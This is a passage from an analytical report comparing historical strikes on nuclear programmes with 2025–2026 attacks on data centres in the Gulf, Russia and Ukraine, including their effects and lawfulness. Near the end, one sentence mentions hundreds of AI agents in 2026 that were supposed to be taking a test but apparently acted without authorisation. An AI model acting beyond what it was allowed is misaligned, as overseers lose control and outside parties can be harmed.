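Whether the raid sped up Iraq's programme therefore depends on what Iraq would have done without it. In the Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain the expertise it would need if it acquired a better, uninspected reactor. Iraq might have taken that step later even without the raid, perhaps with less urgency. The evidence that the raid made the programme more determined and more secret is stronger than the evidence that it sped up progress towards a bomb.

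Before the raid, inspectors could visit the reactor that worried Israel, but the outside world knew little about the more important programme that followed. According to the Belfer Center brief, attacks can lead a country to hide its programme while giving other countries a false sense of security. An attack on a known AI training site could likewise push the most sensitive research out of sight.

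The brief also suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state with only one or two research facilities may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, or find that nobody will sell it the parts. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have careers that depend on the programme continuing. An attack may make such a state more determined to build the bomb. If the same is true of AI, attacks on the United States or China are the least likely to succeed, because both have advanced AI programmes.

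Attacking early has the best chance of delaying a programme, but that is also when the threat is furthest away and the attack is hardest to justify. The same trade-off applies to attacks on AI chip plants.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, and Bush refused. He wrote in his memoirs that the Air Force could have destroyed the target easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would create "severe blowback". That September, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

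Israel said nothing about the target. Syria accused Israel of violating its airspace but did not mention a reactor. It bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid, and Israel officially acknowledged it only in 2018.

This fits Carson's account of how secrecy keeps wars limited. Syria's leaders knew who had bombed them, but because neither government described the attack in public, they faced less pressure to avenge it. But Syria also had other reasons for restraint. Its armed forces were much weaker than Israel's, and an honest complaint would have meant admitting to a reactor it had hidden from the IAEA. We can't tell from this case how much the silence contributed.

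Syria never rebuilt the reactor, so this is the best case for the view that an attack can end a programme. It is also the case least like an attack on a frontier AI site. Al-Kibar had no customers, and one building held most of the programme. The reactor also embarrassed Syria, which gave it a reason to deny that the building had existed. The owner of a large American data centre would have no such reason.

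### Stuxnet and the cyberattacks that followed

Stuxnet was malicious software that broke about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

Iranian engineers did not know at first that they were under attack, because the failures Stuxnet caused looked like the ordinary faults of an unreliable machine. That is probably why Iran did not respond while the damage was happening. But as long as Iran did not know the breakdowns were deliberate, they could not pressure it to negotiate.

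After Stuxnet became public, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic. In August 2012 an attack that many analysts also attribute to Iran wiped data from tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Nobody had accused Saudi Arabia of taking part in Stuxnet. If the attacks were retaliation, Iran responded to damage at a state nuclear plant by disrupting companies, probably because it had access to those companies and not to an American enrichment plant.

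It is difficult to prove that Stuxnet was the reason for the attacks on banks and an oil company. Over the same period, Western governments were cutting Iran off from the international banking system, and other malicious software had attacked its oil industry in spring 2012. Those grievances would explain the choice of targets at least as well. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that states can sabotage an important programme without immediate war, but only weak evidence about how the victim chooses its response.

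### The strikes on Iran in 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a far larger attack on Iran's nuclear programme, hitting plants and air defences and killing scientists and military commanders. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

Iran responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at a US air base in Qatar. It gave notice beforehand, nobody died, and President Trump declared a ceasefire within a day. Iran announced that it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs, which let it claim to have retaliated in full while doing very little harm. Among attacks on nuclear programmes, this is the clearest case of retaliation designed to end the fighting. However, Iran expected to lose a longer war, and it had shown no such restraint against Israel.

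Estimates of the damage differed widely. Trump spoke of total obliteration, while a leaked assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested the damage could have been minor. The director of the CIA said the strikes had severely damaged the programme, and Iran's foreign minister described the damage at Fordow as serious and heavy. The Pentagon later estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by one to two years.

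These disagreements concerned buildings that the United States had watched by satellite for years and inspectors had visited. The stock of enriched uranium was even harder to assess. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, not far from weapons grade, and afterwards the IAEA could not confirm where it was. Iran also passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The strikes damaged the plants but left the attackers knowing less about what remained.

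The delay did not lead to a settlement, though MAIM's supporters expect sabotage to allow time for negotiating one. In February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, a larger war broke out between Iran and the same two attackers, during which Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres in the Gulf. The nuclear programme was only one of the causes, so the second war was not simply a consequence of the first attack. The restraint of the June 2025 exchange also did not carry over into the second war.

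### Washington, Moscow and China's first bomb

In all these cases, the attacker was either much stronger than the target or already at war with it. Two crises over China's nuclear programme were closer to a contest among great powers, and in each, both sides had to consider a third party.

In the early 1960s the United States expected China to become the fifth nuclear power, which alarmed President Kennedy. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes an April 1963 study in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff examined ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ran from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons facilities. The Chiefs thought joint action with Moscow was the best option but saw no guarantee that any of them would work. Officials also discussed sending saboteurs from Taiwan.

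US officials also considered disguising an attack as an accident. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) cites a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting in June 1963. The entry mentions an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants, a passage missing from the US government's published record. Nobody seems to have turned the idea into a plan. Still, it shows that a government weighing a preventive attack may think of passing it off as an error, so its rivals have reason to doubt genuine accidents.

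The United States approached the Soviet Union several times about China's nuclear programme. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, told Kennedy in January 1963 that the two superpowers might together force China to stop, because both feared a nuclear-armed China and a nuclear-armed Germany. In May the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sought a private discussion with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin avoided it, largely because Moscow objected to an American plan to share control of nuclear weapons with America's European allies, and this dispute helped to prevent cooperation against China.

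Officials in Washington remained divided. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a nuclear China would probably be less reckless than people feared. His April 1964 study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify action that would do great political harm or carry serious military risks. He also warned that a strike might miss important facilities and that China could rebuild.

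*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) shows that US estimates of the threat from China's nuclear programme differed widely. Analysts at RAND and in the State Department expected a nuclear-armed China to remain cautious. A Pentagon office, assuming that China's forces would grow quickly, thought that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could kill 100 million Americans. As in today's argument about superintelligence, the two sides disagreed about what the success of the same foreign programme would mean.

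In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked, unilateral US attack on China's nuclear facilities but saw possibilities for joint action with Moscow. Bundy met Dobrynin again later that month, but the Soviets were not interested. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

The Chinese test surprised American intelligence. Aerial photographs had revealed a reactor at Baotou in 1963, so analysts expected a plutonium bomb. The device instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Analysts knew about the plant but did not think it had run long enough to produce the uranium. A strike concentrated on Baotou could therefore have left the source of the bomb's fuel intact. Estimates of the test's date had also been poor. Air Force planners had suggested that it might come in late 1961, while a CIA draft from late 1962 said it would probably come some years after 1963.

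### The Soviet soundings of 1969

Five years later, China had a small nuclear arsenal, and this time the Soviet Union considered attacking. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 50 soldiers, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), which draws on declassified American documents. The Soviets retaliated two weeks later, and the clashes continued through the summer.

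On 18 August, according to a State Department memo of the conversation, a KGB officer named Boris Davydov asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. It is still unclear whether he was testing the reaction to a real plan, trying to frighten China, or both. The State Department called the question a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, writing in the margin that "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly."

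Some Americans saw advantages in a war between the Soviet Union and China. William Hyland, on Kissinger's staff, thought that a limited war would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's bomb. This is the motive behind catalytic conflict, although Hyland was not proposing to cause a war. The State Department's academic consultants warned that even a non-nuclear Soviet strike would destabilise Asia and Europe. They also wanted to avoid "any whiff of collusion" with Moscow.

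American specialists noted in June that China and the Soviet Union each suspected the United States of siding with the other, which made both more nervous. Kissinger later told Nixon that the Soviets were using their questions to create the impression that Washington was secretly advising them. Moscow could frighten China just by asking for Washington's opinion, even if Washington never answered.

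The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) explains that Chinese leaders took the Soviet nuclear threats seriously once they learned that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a first strike. China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, and by October its leaders had left Beijing. Premier Zhou Enlai had already said that China would respond to an attack with a war that would "know no boundaries".

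Border talks began in October. By one reading, the Soviet threat had worked, because China dropped its demand that Moscow call the old border treaties unequal, and CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched". But a settlement took more than another decade, and China kept its nuclear weapons. The pressure also helped to push China towards the United States, and by the end of the year Washington and Beijing were exchanging secret messages through Pakistan.

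The success also depended on nothing going wrong during the alert, when a false warning or a new border clash might have started the war that both governments were trying to avoid. Mutual fear led them to negotiate an end to this crisis, but one case can't show how often that would happen.

It is uncertain how much the United States helped prevent a Soviet nuclear attack on China. The South China Morning Post reports on an official Chinese publication that credits Nixon's intervention with saving China, but the American documents support a smaller role. Nixon approved diplomatic guidance that deplored reports of a planned Soviet strike, but it is unclear whether it was sent, and by then the talks were about to start.

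In October the United States also secretly put its nuclear forces on alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* describes two explanations. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam to negotiate, or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet strike on China. If historians with access to American records can't tell what the alert was meant to signal, Soviet officers at the time could easily have misread it.

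### Asking another power first

As in the two Chinese crises, states that thought about attacking a nuclear programme often approached another government first, to ask for help or permission or to get a sense of how it would react.

| Possible attacker and target | Government it approached | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, against China, 1963–1964 | Soviet Union | Not interested | No attack |
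| Soviet Union, against China, 1969 | United States, among others | No encouragement | No attack |
| Soviet Union, against South Africa, 1970s | United States | No positive response | No attack |
| Israel, against Iraq, 1977 | Iran | Not interested at the time | Iran attacked in 1980, Israel in 1981 |
| Libya, against Israel, after the Osirak raid | Iraq and the Soviet Union | Little interest | No attack |
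| Israel, against Syria, 2007 | United States | Refused | Israel attacked alone |

In four of the six cases, the state that was refused did not attack. The refusals may not have caused this restraint, since these states had other reasons to hesitate. Libya could hardly have carried out the raid alone, and Moscow had to consider China's own weapons. The effect of a refusal is clearest in the 1964 case, because Johnson's advisers had ruled out acting alone without provocation, so the Soviet refusal removed the main remaining option. Israel, which feared its targets most and could reach them by itself, went ahead both times.

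The 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis provides some of the better evidence on whether more parties make such crises more dangerous, and that evidence is mixed. Another great power can restrain an attacker by refusing to help. But sounding out that power can still spread alarm, and the target may suspect two enemies of plotting together when only one is planning anything. Both effects occurred in 1969.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

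Fuhrmann and Kreps's three conditions suggest, as a first guess, that China is a likelier target than the United States. The two countries fought each other in Korea and have divergent interests, so two of the conditions hold whichever of them attacks. The third is that the target has an authoritarian government, as China does. Fuhrmann reports that every state without nuclear weapons whose nuclear programme was attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies considered building a bomb. But these statistics cover only targets without nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China have them.

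Today's great powers differ from the countries attacked in the past mainly in their ability to retaliate. Iraq and Syria could not retaliate against Israel on equal terms, and in peacetime no state in this record has bombed the nuclear plants of a country that could. The 1969 crisis is therefore the most relevant precedent, although China was then far weaker than the Soviet Union. The record gives some reason to expect restraint between today's great powers, but past restraint came from fear of a much larger war, and leaders who thought they were about to lose everything might decide differently.

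AI facilities are also more numerous. Iraq and Syria each had one vital plant. Fuhrmann lists six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy to slow the programme significantly. If an attack on each site had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of destroying all six would be only 26%. To stop American AI, an attacker would have to hit many more sites, run by several companies, and an attack that large would look like the start of a war.

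Commercial ownership alone might not protect AI data centres. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was officially civilian and under inspection. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, which West German companies had been building, and one raid killed a West German engineer. An attack on a working data centre could hurt more outsiders, because the centre may serve customers in dozens of countries, whereas an unfinished power station has no users.

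Progress is harder to observe in AI than in nuclear weapons. American intelligence was wrong by years about China's first bomb, even though bombs need uranium or plutonium and large plants to make them. A nuclear test is also easy to detect, and the Air Force used debris from China's to identify the material within days. A breakthrough in AI research leaves no debris to analyse. Leaders should therefore put less trust in a report that a rival's AI is six months from dominance than in a similar estimate about a nuclear programme.

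AI development may also be harder to set back than a nuclear programme. A state may need years to replace a destroyed reactor, and foreign suppliers may refuse to sell it another, whereas an AI developer can move work to its other sites. Iran's replacement of its broken centrifuges is a better guide than Syria's abandonment of al-Kibar, because Iran could already build the machines itself.

The comparison fits smaller states better. A country that hosts one or two large AI campuses, buys its chips abroad and cannot strike back at a stronger attacker is in a similar position to Iraq in 1981. It would have trouble rebuilding if its suppliers lost confidence. However, many of its data centres may belong to companies from a great power, so an attacker that expected no retaliation from the host could still face it from the United States or China.

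## Attacks on data centres in 2026: the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres run by an American company in two small Gulf states. In September Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres, and Ukraine soon retaliated. Much of the evidence comes from governments justifying an attack or companies reassuring their customers, so the source of each claim matters.

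### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The war began in February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's armed forces and senior leaders. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. On 1 March its drones damaged two facilities in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to Brookings, AWS confirmed structural damage, power cuts and water damage from its fire-suppression systems.

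Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular army, had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. That claim does not explain the attacks on the two sites in the UAE.

Drones hit AWS in Bahrain again in April, as Tangermann reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026). Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, add that an attack about a month after the first strikes damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then issued its list of eighteen technology companies, including Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Meta, and also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned 5-gigawatt campus. In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed,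 according to Martin at the Council on Foreign Relations.

On 15 September AWS told customers that it could not restore the data and computing resources hosted only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach. AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that customers who spread their work across several can keep working if one is lost. It admitted that the drones had damaged more than one zone and that its services were not designed to withstand this.

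Backups of this kind work well against accidents. If each of two sites has an independent 1% chance of burning down in a given year, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But an enemy that can reach one site can usually reach the other. A 1% chance of a war in which the enemy hits both raises the chance of losing both to at least one in 100.

Iran seems to have attacked to apply pressure, and there is little sign that it wanted to slow anyone's AI research. Vogt and Kollars argue that Iran used the strikes to punish important American companies and the regional organisations that relied on them, and to warn of more strikes if its demands were not met. The threat to Stargate UAE came closest to a threat against frontier AI, but it is also consistent with an attempt to apply pressure.

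Iran's strikes were also not retaliation in kind, since Iran was responding to attacks on its forces and leaders. They added a new type of target to a war that Iran was already spreading across the Gulf. Because the United States was already fighting Iran, it is hard to identify any later American attack as the response to Amazon's losses.

### Investment and insurance

The strikes may have slowed AI development more by deterring investors than by damaging facilities. Iran hit ordinary cloud facilities, but according to unnamed sources, the UAE has since been revising its plans for a campus that Iran had only threatened. If Iran's attacks caused that revision, a few drones and a public threat delayed far more computing capacity than the drones destroyed. However, such a large project could change for other reasons.

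AWS has promised to replace damaged equipment. Martin expects customers to ask for assurances that the disruption will not happen again, but he argues that AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which all operate in the region, cannot reasonably give such assurances. He also reports that insuring data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive.

The cost of insurance can change where companies build even if no further attack occurs. Suppose a site costs $10 billion and insurers think there is a 0.1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy it. They need to charge at least $10 million a year to cover their expected losses. If a war nearby raises the chance to 2%, the minimum rises to $200 million a year, which might cancel out the advantage of cheap electricity. Insurers would also worry about having to pay for several sites at once.

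Vogt and Kollars report that investors are still putting money into Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments are committing to data centres that will need several gigawatts.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia aimed its campaign at communications. By 25 September its strikes had critically damaged at least six Ukrainian internet and hosting companies, according to Censor.NET's *Russia continues attacking data centres*. Ukraine's digital ministry said one week of strikes had cut off about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, as the Greek news site Newsbeast reported in *Η Ρωσία έπληξε τα κεντρικά γραφεία* (2026).

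Disruption to customers varied widely. On 25 September a strike damaged a data centre belonging to the telecommunications company Datagroup, which said that backup sites kept all its services running. A day later a strike forced the company Cosmonova to shut its Kyiv data centre, and several television channels went off the air. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) covers both attacks. President Zelensky said that Russia struck a Kyiv data centre twice on 27 September and injured three people, two of them children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026).

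The Parkovyi data centre in central Kyiv never reopened. Its operator announced that the site was beyond repair from 1 October and that clients' data was now at backup sites in the European Union, as UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026) reports.

Russia's defence ministry described its targets as military, and none of its published reasons concerned AI research. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia wanted to disrupt the flow of information, and pointed out that people's lives depend on fast warnings of missiles and drones. Both accounts could be true, because the same networks can carry military data and air-raid alerts.

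### Ukraine's response

On 8 October Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. The site housed two of the three supercomputers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Nobody was hurt, but the site stopped working completely, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). "They keep hitting our data centers — we responded to them," Zelensky told reporters, quoted in Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia*.

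Ukraine struck Yandex's Kaluga site a day later. Russian state media admitted that several sections were out of service, according to Tom's Hardware. On 11 October, Ukraine hit a third Yandex site, in Vladimir. Forbes reported that this site had halted completely, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*.

The next target, on 14 October, was a Sberbank data centre in Balakovo, on the Volga. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and, with Yandex, its leading AI developer. It confirmed the attack but said its services were running normally, according to a Reuters report that KSL published as *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Some Russian commentators concluded that Sberbank protects its sites better than Yandex does. But Martin describes the centre as still under construction, so it may have had few services to disrupt.

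Four days later, Ukraine struck a data centre in St Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte, according to the Associated Press report *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'*, published in Fortune (2026).

The Yandex strikes disrupted banking, online shopping, taxi bookings and AI chatbots, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had practised for the loss of one data centre, but Ukraine disabled three within four days, which was again more than a plan meant for accidents could handle.

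In November Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16% of customers' cloud data and that the other 2.84% was permanently lost, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on its platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). Yandex now makes backups by default. After the second strike it also changed its user agreement to exclude liability for outages caused by drones, shelling or other military action. Customers who cannot buy insurance elsewhere will therefore have to bear those losses.

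### The supercomputers and Russia's lag

The best evidence of whether Ukraine damaged Russian AI is the condition of Yandex's three supercomputers, which is still disputed. In mid-October computing specialists told the publication T-invariant that fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), they reasoned that the cooling systems draw in outside air and could have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning might take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

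On 26 October Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Unlike the specialists, Yandex could inspect the machines, but it has a commercial reason to play down any damage. In mid-November the headline of Udinmwen's *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026) still implied that drones had hit the machines.

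By Yandex's own account, the machines were still offline more than two weeks after the first strike, so the attack interrupted AI work even if every chip survived. It also shows that a developer may be able to save its most valuable equipment after a strike by moving the racks of chips elsewhere. That would be much harder at a site with hundreds of thousands of chips and a gigawatt power supply.

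It is also uncertain whether Ukraine was aiming at the supercomputers. Reuters described the series of attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, and all three machines were in Yandex centres that Ukraine hit. But that overlap could easily have happened by chance. The machines were at two sites, and reports put the number of Yandex's large data centres at five or six. An attacker choosing three centres at random would hit both sites 30% of the time if there were five centres, and 20% of the time if there were six. Ukraine also hit VKontakte, which is mainly a social network, and Zelensky said the reason for the attacks was that Russia had hit Ukrainian data centres.

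(Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media. According to 24 Chasa's *"Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, the internet company Cloudflare found that nearly all the traffic lost from Yandex's search network came from programs that index web pages, and warned that a fall in traffic does not prove that hostile operations have stopped.)

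Estimates of how far Russia was behind in AI before the strikes differ by years. Sberbank puts Russian developers up to nine months behind the American and Chinese leaders, while the Kremlin-aligned university that Martin cites puts Russia as much as three to five years behind. They may be measuring different things, for example chatbot quality in Sberbank's case and the strength of the whole industry in the university's. Sberbank also sells an AI model, GigaChat, so it has an interest in reporting a small gap.

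The strikes look more serious if Russia's lag in AI is nine months than if it is four years. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that full repairs could take up to six months. If Russian AI development stopped for all of that time, a nine-month lag would grow to fifteen months, but a four-year lag would grow only to four and a half years, which would barely change Russia's position.

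Russia's AI industry was already falling behind for other reasons. Chervonenkis, the most powerful of the Yandex machines, ranked 19th in the world before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 but had dropped to 101st by the time of the strikes. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, blames the difficulty of buying modern chips. One Russian internet activist thinks the strikes leave Russia far behind in the AI race, which is compatible with Martin's expectation that they will have almost no effect on the global one.

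The theory of preventive war does not explain these attacks. Nobody seriously expected Yandex to give Russia a decisive strategic advantage, so Ukraine had no preventive reason to attack Yandex's data centres. It attacked them for the usual reasons in an air war.

### Whether the exchange widened the war

Ukraine answered attacks on data centres by attacking data centres, the clearest case of retaliation in kind against such targets. The strikes continued, although in theory a matching response gives both sides an obvious place to stop. In late November Russia's defence ministry reported hitting servers at another data centre, MKM Telecom, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. The strike on Dnipro followed on 2 December.

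It is less clear whether Ukraine's response reduced the number of Russian strikes. CNews lists several Russian strikes on data centres in September and early October, then none until December. The list leaves out MKM Telecom, however, so this gap is not enough to show that the strikes paused.

The same type of attack also harmed the two sides unequally. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, whereas Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia. Russia hit many smaller sites, while the facilities that Ukraine hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. Moscow may therefore have seen Ukraine's reply as a large escalation, even if Kyiv considered it equal.

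Russian companies are now looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*. Foreign backups at first make attacks on domestic data centres less useful. They protect data partly because an enemy would have to either leave it intact or widen the war by attacking another country. Russia would face this choice over Ukrainian data stored in the European Union, most of whose members belong to NATO.

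Data centres became a new target, but the strikes on them do not seem to have changed the course of the war. Russia kept bombing Ukraine's power grid, as it had long done, and Ukraine kept attacking oil refineries and the warehouses of online retailers. The damage to data centres was minor compared with the damage to refineries. By mid-November Ukrainian attacks had disrupted or stopped 15 of Russia's 35 largest refineries, according to Reuters figures in RMF24's *Ukraińcy trafiają tysiąc kilometrów od frontu. Kolejna ciężka noc dla Rosjan*.

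US pressure over oil may have protected Russian refineries without protecting data centres. President Trump blamed high fuel prices on Ukraine's refinery strikes and wanted them to stop, and Ukraine reportedly paused them for about two weeks in October. The strikes resumed at the end of the month, so the pause probably included the day of the VKontakte strike.

The war with Iran also affected the war in Ukraine. It had used up American stocks of Patriot interceptors, which Ukraine needs against ballistic missiles, and the Associated Press reports that Russia stepped up its air attacks while they were scarce. It is uncertain how much the shortage exposed data centres, because Russia hit several of them with drones, which other weapons can shoot down. But the shortage shows that a state can weaken another country's defences by fighting a third, a danger that models with only two parties leave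 out.

The strike on Balakovo may have been the most dangerous moment. The Sberbank data centre there is close to a hydroelectric station and to the nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. Neither reported any damage. If a drone had gone off course and hit the nuclear plant, Russia would have had to decide whether Ukraine had meant to do it, and many people abroad would have asked the same question.

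### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict does not protect data centres as a class. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, a data centre is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but most governments regard this definition as binding on everyone.

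The argument that a data centre is a military objective usually rests on its use, meaning what it does now, or its purpose, meaning what its owner or government intends to do with it. A centre that holds bank records and also processes satellite images for an army is a dual-use object. On the usual view, the military work makes it a military objective, even if that work is a small part of the total. However, an attacker that could disable the military part separately should do so.

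The remaining protection for civilians comes mainly from proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand. If a company had quietly moved all its military customers to a backup site, an attack on the old site could still be lawful, even though it would achieve little.

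This test is hard to apply to data centres for two reasons. First, most of the harm comes from lost services, and lawyers disagree about how much of that to count. A delayed taxi should count for little or nothing, but a missing air-raid warning can kill people. Second, lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" under the existing rules. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought it was not. On that view, Yandex and Amazon's loss of customer data would not by itself count as damage to a civilian object. Many other lawyers reject this view because it leaves most of a modern society's records unprotected.

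The attackers gave the following reasons in 2026.

| Site | Attacker's stated reason | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bahrain | It supported American military and intelligence operations | Brookings |
| Parkovyi, Kyiv | It processed and transmitted data for the Ukrainian army | Sputnik |
| New-Telco, Ukraine | It exchanged internet traffic for the defence ministry | CNews |
| United DC, Ukraine | It provided international communications for Ukraine's special services | CNews |
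| Dnipro | It supported the processing of intelligence and satellite images | CNews |
| Yandex, Sasovo | Russia kept hitting Ukrainian data centres | Babel |

Russia's reasons have the right legal form, because each connects a particular building to a military use, but they vary and outsiders can't easily check them. Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026) quotes the defence ministry as calling the De Novo centre in Kyiv a major exchange point for military internet traffic, while CNews says the Ukrainian army used it to process intelligence. Both could be true. But calling the campaign a "mandatory digital detox" makes it sound as if the purpose was to deprive ordinary people of the internet, which would not justify an attack.

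Iran's claim about Bahrain also concerned use, but its list of eighteen companies is not based on use. The law applies to each object separately, so a company's military contracts at one site do not make its other sites lawful targets. The rules on military objectives also do not determine whether Iran had any right to use force on the territory of the UAE and Bahrain.

Zelensky's reason is politically understandable, but Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine cannot justify the attack on Sasovo just by pointing to Russian attacks on its own data centres. It would need to show that the site had a military use or purpose. President Putin's order that private data centres reserve capacity for the government might help its case, but only if some of that capacity was for the armed forces. The treaty also has special rules for military targets near nuclear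 power plants, which would apply to Balakovo if an attack there risked releasing radiation.

An attack on a commercial training site would be harder to justify than attacks on most of these targets. If a state bombed the site because the finished model might help a rival's army in three years, the site may not yet be contributing to military action, and the expected advantage would be uncertain rather than definite. The case would be stronger if the armed forces had ordered the model for a particular weapon. In peacetime, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all, because the United Nations Charter generally forbids it except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. An attack meant to prevent a distant threat would be difficult to defend on either ground.

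### Attacks within existing wars

None of these strikes hit a frontier training site, and all of them happened during wars. Iran, Russia and Ukraine could each add data centres to a long list of targets without starting a new conflict, whereas a peacetime strike by China or the United States would start one.

Ukraine's attacks are still relevant to conflicts between nuclear powers. They damaged the data centres of Russia's leading AI companies, and Russia, which has nuclear weapons, did not use them in response. An attack on such sites therefore does not necessarily cause a nuclear war. But Russia had already put up with attacks on much more important targets, and its leaders had no reason to think that losing Yandex's computers would put the country at a rival's mercy. Washington or Beijing might think that losing a frontier site would leave them in that position.

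We also learn little from the strikes about how states might misread an attack, because the victims did not have to work out whether a fire was an accident or which of several rivals had caused it. Iranian state media explained the attack on Bahrain, Russia's defence ministry announced many of its own strikes, and Zelensky confirmed the attack on Sasovo the same day.

A small attack stands out less during a war. Russia claimed to have shot down 343 Ukrainian drones in one night in late November, so a few more reaching a data centre would have been a small part of that night's fighting. In peacetime, a single drone hitting an American or Chinese training site could start a crisis.

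## Case reports: accidents, unauthorised AI agents and misread signals

In the strikes of 2026 the attackers mostly identified themselves, but in other incidents officials were unsure whether anyone had attacked them, and why. Those responsible have included Californian schoolboys and, in 2026, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to be taking a test. No government retaliated in any of these cases, but for different reasons, some of which would not apply between the United States and China.

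### Solar Sunrise, 1998

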